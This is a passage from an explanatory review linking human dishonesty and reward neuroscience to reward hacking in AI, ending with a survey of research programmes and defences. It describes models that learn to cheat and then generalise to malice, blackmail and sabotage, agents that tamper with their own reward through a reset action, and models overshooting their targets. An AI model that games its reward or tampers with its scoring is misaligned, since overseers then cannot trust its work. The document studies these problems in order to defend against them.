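Later experiments with dice did not find that dishonesty grew with repetition. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people roll a die in private 90 times and told them that higher reported numbers would earn them more money, though everyone in fact got the same bonus. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the actual reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so if anything lying declined (p = 0.052). In a second experiment, 46 people made 180 reports each, and lying did not change significantly over time, even when participants believed that only one randomly chosen roll would count for payment, as in Garrett's study. These results suggest that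 dishonesty does not generally grow with repetition, but they do not refute Garrett's result, because participants also had to remember strings of letters and because reporting a die roll differs from estimating pennies.

People also tend to lie less than they could. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* reports that only about 2.5% of participants in private dice games lied as much as possible. A common explanation is that people can tell a small lie and still think of themselves as honest, though they may also want their reports to look believable.

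Researchers can test the role of self-image by telling some people "Don't cheat" and others "Don't be a cheater", since the second wording ties cheating to the kind of person they are. In a registered replication in Japan, *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors*, people who read "Don't be a cheater" cheated least. But the phrase is unusual in Japanese, so it may have worked only because it attracted more attention.

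Other famous results in this field have failed to replicate. *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating* describes an experiment in which people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat at all. Verschuere and colleagues later failed to replicate the effect. In 2012, researchers reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which five of those researchers co-wrote, found no such effect in six new experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because one of its experiments rested on fabricated data. Dan Ariely co-wrote both that paper and Garrett's study, but the retraction does not concern Garrett's data.

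Research on moral licensing, the theory that a good deed makes people feel free to behave badly, has similar problems. According to *Licensing via Credentials*, correcting for unpublished results shrinks the average effect to 0.18 standard deviations by one method and to about zero by another.

### A bad character or a stronger habit

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model infers what kind of agent it is. Human writing links cheating with lying and malice, so a model that learns to cheat may start to behave like a character who also lies and acts maliciously. The other explanation is that reward strengthens a general tendency to cheat, which then appears in new situations.

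An experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisit supports the first explanation. GPT models trained to write insecure code without warning the user became malicious in unrelated conversations. When the user in the training examples asked for the same code to teach a security class, the models stayed well behaved on ordinary questions, so the difference must have come from the requests. However, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing material for a class.

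Jose and Stastny's result with documents about consequences is even harder to explain by a stronger tendency to cheat, because there is no obvious reason why such a tendency would change how a model reasons about moral dilemmas. The result makes sense if learning to hack brings out whatever traits the model associates with hackers.

Inoculation is weaker evidence than it first appears. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that part of its effect comes from training with a fixed prompt, which ties the behaviour to that prompt whatever the prompt means. A general tendency to cheat could be tied to a prompt in the same way. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack made it more responsive to graders' preferences, which also fits a tendency that reward has strengthened.

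For models, the first explanation looks better, at least for misconduct that brings no reward. The model may not be inferring anything in the strict sense, since a learned association between cheating and malice would be enough. Both explanations could be partly true, with a stronger tendency to cheat leading to more hacks and the association leading to the sabotage.

It is not yet clear that one act of cheating generally leads to others in people. Garrett's theory also differs from both explanations, because lying could get easier as the discomfort fades, without a change in self-image or a stronger habit. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* reports that greater activity in a brain region that restrains impulses was associated with honesty in frequent cheaters and with cheating in mostly honest people. This suggests that people differ in what they do by default, but not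 that cheating once changes the default.

### An experiment that could separate them

For models, researchers could train three groups of copies of a model on the same coding problems, rewarding the same hack equally in each group. The prompts would permit the hack in one group, forbid it in another, and contain irrelevant sentences of similar length in the third. The added sentences would vary between problems so that no fixed phrase could become a cue. Permission makes models learn to hack sooner, so all the copies should train on the same set of recorded hacks. The researchers would then remove the added sentences and test for blackmail, sabotage and cheating on new kinds of tasks.

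If models infer a character from their own behavior, misconduct should be most common in the group that hacked against the rules and least common in the group that had permission. If reward only strengthens a tendency to cheat, all three groups should misbehave about equally. The researchers would also need to repeat the tests with sentences from each group's training, in case permission had only hidden the misconduct.

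People choose whether to cheat, so researchers can't assign them a history of cheating. They could instead vary whether people think an earlier act was cheating. Participants would take a paid quiz with the answers printed on the back of the sheet and no rule about looking. Afterwards, the experimenters would tell a random half that looking had been allowed and the other half that it had been against the rules. Everyone would keep the money and then play a private dice game run by a different experimenter.

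Among people who had looked, both halves would have received the same reward, so if that reward strengthened a habit, they should lie equally in the dice game. If people instead draw conclusions about their own character, those who learn that they broke a rule should lie more, unless guilt makes them more careful. A reminder about rules might also make anyone more honest, so the experiment needs the people who did not look as a comparison. They would hear the same announcements but have no cheating of their own to reinterpret.

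## Where the brain's rewards come from

In the experiments on cheating, engineers wrote the model's reward function and an experimenter decided what a die roll paid. Nobody writes the brain's reward function, yet a newborn finds milk rewarding and pain punishing. Prediction errors explain how milk changes the baby's behaviour but not why milk is a reward. To explain that, we need to know why evolution produced these rewards and how the brain computes them from the state of the body. It is harder still to explain how an innate system comes to reward things that evolution could not have specified in advance, such as a colleague's respect.

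### Evolution as a search for reward functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as a search for a reward function. They start with a type of learner, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function that scores the learner's whole life. To test a reward function, they have the learner learn from it in many of these environments and average the fitness scores. The optimal reward function has the highest average. The learner never receives the fitness score and learns only from its reward.

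The obvious guess is that the best reward is fitness itself, but in their simulations it wasn't. In the first simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

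| State of the agent | Fitness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only reward function penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents strongly averse to thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

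With unlimited time, a reward for food alone would have been enough, because temporal-difference learning would have carried the value of food back to the water that makes eating possible. With the innate penalty, agents don't have to discover this connection within one lifetime. Each agent still has to learn where the water is, because that changes from one environment to the next.

In the second simulation, food sits in closed boxes, and the agent must open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, and ate at almost their full rate as soon as food appeared.

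A limited learner can therefore learn better from a proxy than from the goal itself. The proxy also leaves a loophole, because these agents would have kept opening boxes even if the food had never come.

Other simulations suggest that evolution refines a reward only as far as survival depends on it. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), where simulated agents breed and die, rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. Some mismatch between reward and fitness is normal because, according to the paper, evolution aligns them only slowly, while the behaviour that fitness requires keeps changing as populations evolve.

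### Reward as the relief of a need

Singh's account leaves open how a brain turns the state of the body into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that the brain measures how far the body is from an ideal state, called the set point, and that anything that brings it closer is rewarding:

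reward = distance from the set point before − distance after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10. An animal at level 4 is 6 units away. If it eats 3 units of food, it reaches level 7, which is 3 units away, so the meal's reward is 6 − 3 = +3. An animal at level 9 is 1 unit away. The same meal takes it to level 12, which is 2 units away, so the meal's reward is 1 − 2 = −1, which makes it a punishment.

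The full theory covers several needs at once and raises the distances to a power. If we square the distance, for example, the same meal is worth 27 at level 4 and 45 at level 1, so food becomes more rewarding as hunger grows. With suitable powers, thirst also makes food less attractive, and the animal prefers a reliable supply to a gamble with the same average.

The theory gives an unexpected reason for impatience. Using the simple distance again, an animal at level 4 that eats two meals receives rewards of +3 and +3. Another animal at level 4 fasts first, falls to level 1 and then eats three meals, receiving −3, +3, +3 and +3. Both plans add up to 6, so a learner that doesn't discount future rewards has no reason to avoid the fast. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating at once is worth 5.70 and fasting first is worth 4.32. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, as long as a learner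 discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point, with earlier deviations counting for more.

It also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, as we would expect from a learner rewarded for staying near its set point, but not from a thermostat that responds only after the temperature falls.

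Digestion is too slow to provide the reward for each bite, so in this theory the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much relief is coming. Saccharin is rewarding because the estimate is too high. The estimate can also be too low. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach, although both relieved their thirst. The estimate doesn't explain all of the reward, since mice learn to prefer a flavour that accompanies glucose in the stomach.

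To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for delicious food, regardless of how much the animal needs it. If T is 2, the meal at level 9 is worth +1 instead of −1, so an animal that has had enough keeps eating. Unlike the dopamine surge in Redish's model of addiction, T is part of the reward, so the value of the food stops rising. However, T mostly restates the fact that people overeat tasty food and does little to explain it.

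There is good evidence that bodily needs affect the dopamine system. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, makes dopamine neurons more active, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored energy, make them less active. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on the body's need for sodium. None of this shows that the brain subtracts one distance from another. A sharper test would vary the size of a drink. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, reward should rise with the size of the drink until the drink would overshoot the set point, then fall. In several rival models, reward keeps rising as the drink gets larger.

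### Do bounded rewards prevent hacking?

An agent that wants 10 units of something has no reason to collect 10,000, so some AI safety researchers have proposed rewards with a natural limit as a safer target for machines.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. All 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that received only the reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer then added an action that reset every need to zero, a simple form of reward tampering. Across four versions of the experiment, agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

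An agent that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75 per episode, however often it presses the reset button, because each of the three needs starts at 0.5 and the distance is the sum of their squares (3 × 0.5² = 0.75). On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned at least 1.46, with one or two presses along the way. The agents therefore earned much less reward than they could have, so this isn't a typical reward hack.

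In one version, the agents pressed the button on 6% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random, so they weren't pressing it compulsively either. Mostly, they failed to learn anything definite. This may be partly because a reset removes the needs that the key and the door would have relieved, so the key and the door stop being rewarding. But that doesn't explain why agents with needs and a button succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs, while agents with no needs succeeded in 11 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 succeeded.

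In a second paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a search like the one Singh and colleagues describe, instead of designing the needs by hand. The search took 1,560 training runs. The winning reward function mainly rewarded new views and the first pickup, drop and door-opening of each episode. It helped on a task that the search had not included, where agents succeeded in 46% of episodes on average over training, compared with 0.4% for agents rewarded only for the task. But when Metoyer added the reset action, which had also been absent from the search, average success on a familiar task fell from 83% to 14%. Agents rewarded only for that task had averaged 29%.

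A search for reward functions can reject only those that fail in the environments used to test them. This may also explain why people have so little protection against refined cocaine or an electrode in the brain, neither of which existed while human rewards were evolving. However, Metoyer tested only artificial agents.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect a limit when they receive each reward as text. At each step the model chose how much to eat, and its level also drifted at random. It earned 1 point per unit eaten, but whenever its level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten games of 100 steps, and both mostly stayed near the target.

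With two independent needs, both models sometimes pushed one of them far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one game, GPT-4o mini ate 15 units for the second need, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325. That need finished 10,978 units above its target of 100. By then the model was losing about 110,000 points per step, while eating 325 units earned it 325 points.

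As Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out, this only resembles reward hacking, because the model was losing reward. They suggest that models may copy their own earlier answers, assume by default that more is better, or neglect one goal because training usually adds goals together. The regular steps of five look like a model continuing a number series, which favours the first explanation. Researchers could test it by hiding the earlier steps from the model, since the current levels are enough to choose well. Both models are far behind current ones, and *BioBlue* gives no overall failure rate, so it is a poor guide to today's systems.

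### A teacher inside the brain

The body has sensors for glucose and salt but none for friendship. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how the brain rewards things like friendship anyway, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains it.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It runs reflexes and serves as the brain's reward function. It also has its own visual processing in the superior colliculus, which detects faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize faces. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another mainly because their steering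 subsystems reward different things, not because their learning subsystems differ much.

The steering subsystem has no access to learned concepts. Suppose a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. Some innate circuit has presumably produced a negative reward. But evolution can't have built the concept "scientist" into that circuit, or specified which neurons in the cortex would come to represent it.

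Byrnes proposes that the brain has a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. For example, an innate circuit may trigger laughter when a baby detects a hint of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A predictor for laughter receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps the inputs that help predict the laugh, and weakens the rest. As the child comes to recognise a particular playmate, the neurons that represent the playmate become useful inputs. Eventually the thought of the playmate is enough to activate the predictor. The steering subsystem can then respond to the predictor's output with a reward, although it has no concept of a friend. Shame could work the same way if another predictor learned which social situations come before some innate unpleasant reaction.

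One of these predictors estimates how rewarding a thought is, which is close to value in temporal-difference learning. Others would predict crying, goosebumps or running away, and Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of predictors. Unlike in ordinary temporal-difference learning, the predictions feed back into the circuit that computes the reward. The reward models used to train language models also turn learned predictions into reward. If Byrnes is right, we would expect the brain's predictors to have exploitable errors, as reward models do. Growing fond of a character in a television series may be an example.

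### What the evidence supports

The basic division has some anatomical support. According to the essay, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A system full of specific innate rules should need more specialised parts than a general learning system. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and temperature, so the finding doesn't show how many of the cell types help to compute rewards.

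Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse is reunited with others. The need for company seems to grow the longer a mouse is alone, much like the need for food in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit that controls mating by combining the mouse's internal drive with physical contact. Both findings support the existence of innate social rewards, but neither shows how a learned concept could trigger one.

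The best evidence that rewards can depend on something learned comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. The reward therefore depends on comparison with a memory that no innate circuit could contain. The error signals also depend on the situation. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses them, and the bird performs the song without changing it. These findings are roughly what Byrnes's theory requires, but nobody has shown that the comparison comes from a predictor trained the way he describes.

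Fruit flies provide evidence for many separate teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of their main learning centre. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed in software that simple innate signals can lead to complex concepts. Their model of an infant started with only an attraction to faces and a detector for one object making another move. It used the detector to learn what hands look like, then learned to judge where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands.

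The rest of the theory is conjecture. Byrnes expects most of the predictors to be in and around the striatum, but nobody has identified one that links a concept such as "friend" to an innate social reward. According to the essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, he has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms. Testing the theory properly would probably require much better maps of the brain, and several groups are seeking funding to make them.

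### Inferring the reward function from data

Researchers could try to work out the brain's reward function from measurements instead of starting from a theory. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes inferring it from a combination of behaviour, brain structure and recordings of neural activity.

Behaviour alone can't identify a reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. Two of Singh's agents are a less trivial example. One is rewarded only for not being hungry, and has learned that it must drink before it can eat. The other also has an innate penalty for thirst. After long practice, both go back and forth between food and water. They would differ only if someone removed the food, because the first agent would eventually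 stop seeking water and the second would not.

Mistakes make it even harder to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may have a reward function that ranks cigarettes above health, or may discount the future heavily.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a related distinction between the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve and the objective it uses internally to choose actions. Perfect inference from behaviour would recover only the first. Even a bottle cap has an objective of the first kind, which is to behave as it does.

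Neural data could rule out some of the candidates. If dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, their response to a completely unexpected drink, with no further reward to follow, should be close to the reward itself. Researchers could give animals unexpected drinks of different sizes at different levels of thirst and map how the response changes. This would also test whether the reward falls when a drink overshoots the set point. The map would show the brain's estimate of the drink's benefit, including any errors, which a description of the reward function should include. But if Namboodiri's group is right that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, the map would show something other than this estimate. Brain anatomy could help check the result by showing which cells in the hypothalamus can influence the dopamine neurons.

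Even if we knew the brain's reward function perfectly, it might not work the same way in a machine. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function relative to a particular learner and range of environments. Their agents benefited from a penalty for thirst because they learned slowly, and a faster learner might not need it. Similarly, a reward function that makes a child kind, given a child's brain and twenty years among people, could affect an AI system quite differently.

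### Would this help to align AI?

Byrnes hopes to find out how human brains produce compassion and use similar methods in AI. He expects developers to turn to brain-like designs that learn continually, because he doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. He admits that if he is wrong, his theory has little relevance to AI safety. That possibility is a serious problem for the theory, because language models have kept improving quickly without a steering subsystem. But some of the underlying ideas don't depend on the design. Developers of language models still have to choose what to reward, and Singh's finding that the best reward can differ from the goal might apply there too.

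Addiction is a different kind of objection, since it shows that the brain's own reward function can be tampered with. The essay describes addiction as a failure of the brain's internal teaching. Defenders of the theory could reply that most people who try a drug don't become addicted, but some of this protection probably comes from outside the reward function. Drugs cost money, other people disapprove, and nobody can reach their own dopamine neurons without surgery. Metoyer's agents also learned their task once each press carried a penalty. An AI system that can edit files on the computer that scores it might have much easier access to its reward than people have to theirs.

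AI safety researchers most often object that evolution failed to align us. *Risks from Learned Optimization* points out that the human brain's objective differs from evolution's, and the use of contraception is an example.

This is good reason to doubt that searching for a high-scoring reward function will produce an agent that wants what the searcher wanted. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who doesn't propose to repeat evolution's search. He asks whether innate signals reliably produce particular motives within one lifetime. Hunger leads nearly everyone to value food, and most children become attached to their caregivers. Concern for strangers is much less reliable, and the same brain also supports cruelty and the pursuit of status, which an engineer who copied the whole system would copy too. The essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different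 social instincts, which might show which signals an engineer could leave out.

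## Joint research programmes and what they have produced

Comparing the steering circuits of several species would cost far more than one laboratory can afford. Programmes that combine brain research with AI have existed for more than a decade, and some of the newer ones have large budgets. These programmes rarely include reward hacking among their aims. A government-led fund that began in 2025 does include it, but its research agenda on the problem contains no neuroscience.

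### Partnerships with published results

The clearest results came from a collaboration between Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Their 2020 study of distributional coding in dopamine neurons was inexpensive for neuroscience because the team mostly reanalysed recordings that Uchida's group already had. The partners wanted to know how the brain represents reward and did not aim to prevent reward hacking.

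Zeb Kurth-Nelson, who co-wrote the study, also worked at a centre for computational psychiatry that the Max Planck Society and University College London opened in 2014. The centre studies mental illness and ageing. Computational psychiatry uses models of learning and decision-making to describe mental illness. It has produced many models of symptoms but has changed little in how doctors treat patients. Kurth-Nelson had earlier worked with Redish on mixed time horizons, and later helped to write the commentary on the brain's diverse goals. Much of the exchange between the fields depends on a few people like him.

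Researchers from both sides also meet at RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision-making. Albrecht (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM) 2025*, divides its participants into a "dry" community (AI and robotics) and a "wet" one (neuroscience, psychology and behavioural economics). The conference first met in Princeton in 2013 and held its sixth meeting in Dublin in June 2025. Its executive committee includes Richard Sutton, Peter Dayan and Satinder Singh, whose work on prediction errors and the origin of rewards underlies much of the research on both sides. RLDM keeps no permanent proceedings, so papers appear elsewhere and it is hard to tell which ones the conference made possible. Its *Program at a Glance* lists talks in Dublin on habits, compulsivity and the timing of dopamine signals, but none with reward hacking in its title.

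### Workshops and roadmaps

In November 2024 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a two-day workshop on NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024), 193 people attended in person and 1,749 online. They discussed shared data standards, simulated brains and chips that use as little energy as neurons. The work closest to the brain's reward circuits was probably a prize-winning poster by Aditya Nair of Caltech, who used machine learning to find neural mechanisms of aggression.

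A call for applications followed in February 2026. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) invites proposals until September 2027 for linked brain databases, interpretable models and energy-efficient hardware. The call has no dedicated funding, so applicants compete through NIH's general grant schemes. Neither document mentions reward hacking.

The National Science Foundation held its own workshop in August 2025, with about 70 researchers and programme managers. The resulting roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* by Zador, Fellous and colleagues, identifies three gaps in current AI: it can't handle the physical world, it doesn't keep learning after training, and it wastes energy and data. Reward hacking isn't one of the three. The closest item in the roadmap is a plan for robots with something like a pain reflex within five years, and robots with internal goals in ten to twenty.

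*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by fifteen authors released by the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder, assesses eight proposals and expresses hope that inferring the brain's reward functions could provide "effective defenses against reward-hacking". It acknowledges that this is a long way off. One approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see whose internal activity best matches the brain's. For vision, the best matches have hardly improved in six years. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting English speakers' brain responses to podcasts. If two such different objectives fit equally well, the match can't identify the brain's own objective.

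### A proposal to map five brains

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who co-wrote the roadmap, have a more concrete plan, published by the US think tank IFP. They want Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years to map every cell and connection in the brains of five small mammals. About $50 million of the total would buy equipment and $100 million would run it. The animals are a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Marblestone and Payne expect the maps to help with "safe reward design", though they don't use the term reward hacking.

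So far this is only a proposal, and both authors run organisations that do this kind of work. The schedule is also ambitious, with a map of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, planned for the first year and a map of a whole mouse brain for the second.

The comparison between species also has a weakness, because with one vole and two mice, a difference in wiring could reflect pair-bonding, any other difference between voles and mice, or variation between individual animals. Nor does a wiring diagram show when cells fire. Participants in NIH's workshop asked for "dynamic connectomes", maps that also record how a network changes over time. Wiring diagrams could still narrow the search a great deal, because an experimenter who knows the candidate cells can silence them one group at a time.

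### Grants for brain-inspired AI

Smaller grants have mostly paid for tools. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* gives projects between $10,000 and just over $300,000, and the institute awards about $5 million a year in total. Past recipients worked on a cheaper way to map brains with light microscopes and on simulating how a brain grows from a single cell. Foresight is now shifting the programme's focus and plans to fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

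At Stanford, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute and the university's AI institute offer teams up to $125,000 for one year. In 2022 the funded projects included one to track Parkinson's disease from where people look in daily life and another to decode silent speech. Both projects apply AI to medicine, and neither studies reward.

Astera, a private research organisation, is committing a much larger sum: over $1 billion over a decade for brain-inspired AI, with a neuroscience division working alongside. Its co-founder McCaleb (2026) announces this in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, and lists the alignment of current systems as an unsolved problem but doesn't mention reward hacking. One of the team's research questions is how an agent can tell which action earned a reward when rewards are rare. A good answer would make agents learn faster from any reward,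 including a faulty one.

### A fund that names reward hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

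AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* makes preventing the exploitation of reward functions a priority. One of its open questions is what happens when developers keep patching the loopholes they find. Suppose a set of training tasks has 50 crude loopholes and 10 subtle ones, and each review finds 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. After one round of repairs, 5 crude and 9 subtle loopholes remain, so the total falls from 60 to 14 but the subtle share rises from a sixth to nearly two thirds. A model that still learns to hack after this will have learned mostly from the loopholes its developers are worst at finding.

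Psychology is relevant because people rate models' answers. One question in AISI's *Cognitive Science* is whether weighting raters by their confidence would improve the training signal. Say two raters are 55% sure that a program works and a third is 95% sure that it fails. A majority vote passes it. If the raters judge independently and their confidence is accurate, combining the odds gives about 13 to 1 that the program fails. But if a polished explanation misleads all three, so that each is 70% sure that a broken program works, the same method gives about 13 to 1 that it works. Training on such ratings would reward a model for polishing its explanations, so it matters whether raters make the same mistakes.

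One funded project explicitly mentions reward hacking. According to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Canada, the statistician Linglong Kong will get $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend. Kong will test whether a statistical method of continual retraining can correct cheating and the wider misconduct that may follow. The project involves machine learning and statistics, but no brain research.

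Amii announced the grant in February 2026, so there has been little time for results. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications have closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI had earlier promised a second round that summer.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning and helps run RLDM, also made the best-known argument against borrowing from the brain. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years trying to capture how experts understand the game, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed much the same course. Sutton says that building in what we think we know helps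 at first and later gets in the way. The same could be true of circuits copied from the hypothalamus.

Zador and colleagues answer that the big ideas came from neuroscience and industry only scaled them up. Convolutional networks, which grew out of studies of the visual cortex, are a good example. Dopamine is a weaker one, because Sutton and Barto say they worked out the prediction error independently of recordings from dopamine neurons. That idea owed more to the psychology of conditioning. Even if every big idea so far had come from neuroscience, that wouldn't show that the next useful one will.

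The sceptics can point to defences against reward hacking that came from machine learning, including inoculation prompting, detectors that read a model's internal activity, and tests with planted loopholes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort the remedies into three groups: making the reward signal less crude, limiting how strongly training optimises for it, and updating the evaluator along with the model.

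A standard method in the second group has the training algorithm maximise

average score − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how much the model's choices have changed, and β sets the price of change. Suppose honest work averages 6 points at a distance of 1, and an exploit averages 10 points at a distance of 8. With β at 0.5, the exploit wins by 6 to 5.5. With β at 1, honest work wins by 5 to 2. But a new and honest method that averages 9 points at a distance of 8 would also lose, by 5 to 1. The penalty blocks improvement along with cheating.

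Newer methods are designed to be more selective. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction in which training moves a model's weights shifts much more in runs that lead to hacking than in clean runs. They therefore restricted each update to directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematical tasks, this delayed hacking and preserved more of the model's ability. However, delaying hacking does not eliminate it, and the method requires a clean reference.

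*IR³* (2026) describes splitting an estimated reward into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking, then retraining the model on the difference. In one version, the penalty rises automatically when hacking exceeds a set ceiling and eases when hacking falls. The paper compares this version to a thermostat and another to an immune response, but the biological comparison is only a metaphor.

### What a better learner should be rewarded for

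Sutton's argument covers how a system should learn but not what it should be rewarded for. More computing power would only help the cleaning robot find the drain sooner. Defenders of brain research therefore concentrate on the training signal. Byrnes would copy selected innate drives but not the adult brain's learned circuits, an approach compatible with most of what Sutton says.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* illustrates the possible benefit with a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If its rewards faded like hunger, it would probably stop long before that. But the hunger-like needs of Metoyer's small agents stopped being useful once the agents had a button that reset those needs. A reward function taken from the brain would need protection against tampering like any other, and machine learning would probably have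 to provide it.

Nobody seems to have used a reward function measured in an animal to reduce reward hacking in a language model. The reply to Sutton is a good reason to run that experiment, but the record of working defences still favours the sceptics. The two fields already share one tool, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *IR³* relies on it, and the Amaranth roadmap proposes using it on animals.

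### Obstacles to working together

Machine learning changes much faster than research on people can be completed. Corvol's study of compulsions in Parkinson's patients followed people for up to five years, and the brain-mapping project would take as long, while ChatGPT is less than five years old as of December 2026. A joint study should therefore ask a question that will still matter after current models are replaced, such as how an imbalance between positive and negative updates affects learning, and repeat the machine-learning experiments whenever a new model appears.

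Access to models is also uneven. Højmark and colleagues could run their belief test on four stages of o3's training because some of them worked at OpenAI. The Alignment Project offers computing time and credits for commercial models, and the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon when the project launched. With such credits, a psychologist can question a commercial model but cannot retrain an early checkpoint with a different reward. Researchers can do this with open models, which would be good enough for many of the experiments proposed so far.

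Data from patients are much scarcer than data from mice. Neuroscientists have imaged up to a million neurons at once in a mouse. In people, single-cell recordings from the dopamine-producing midbrain come mostly from surgery for Parkinson's disease, which has already killed many of the dopamine cells researchers want to study. Frank's study of medication and learning was very small. Pooling patients across hospitals would help, but only if the hospitals used the same tasks and recorded doses in the same way.

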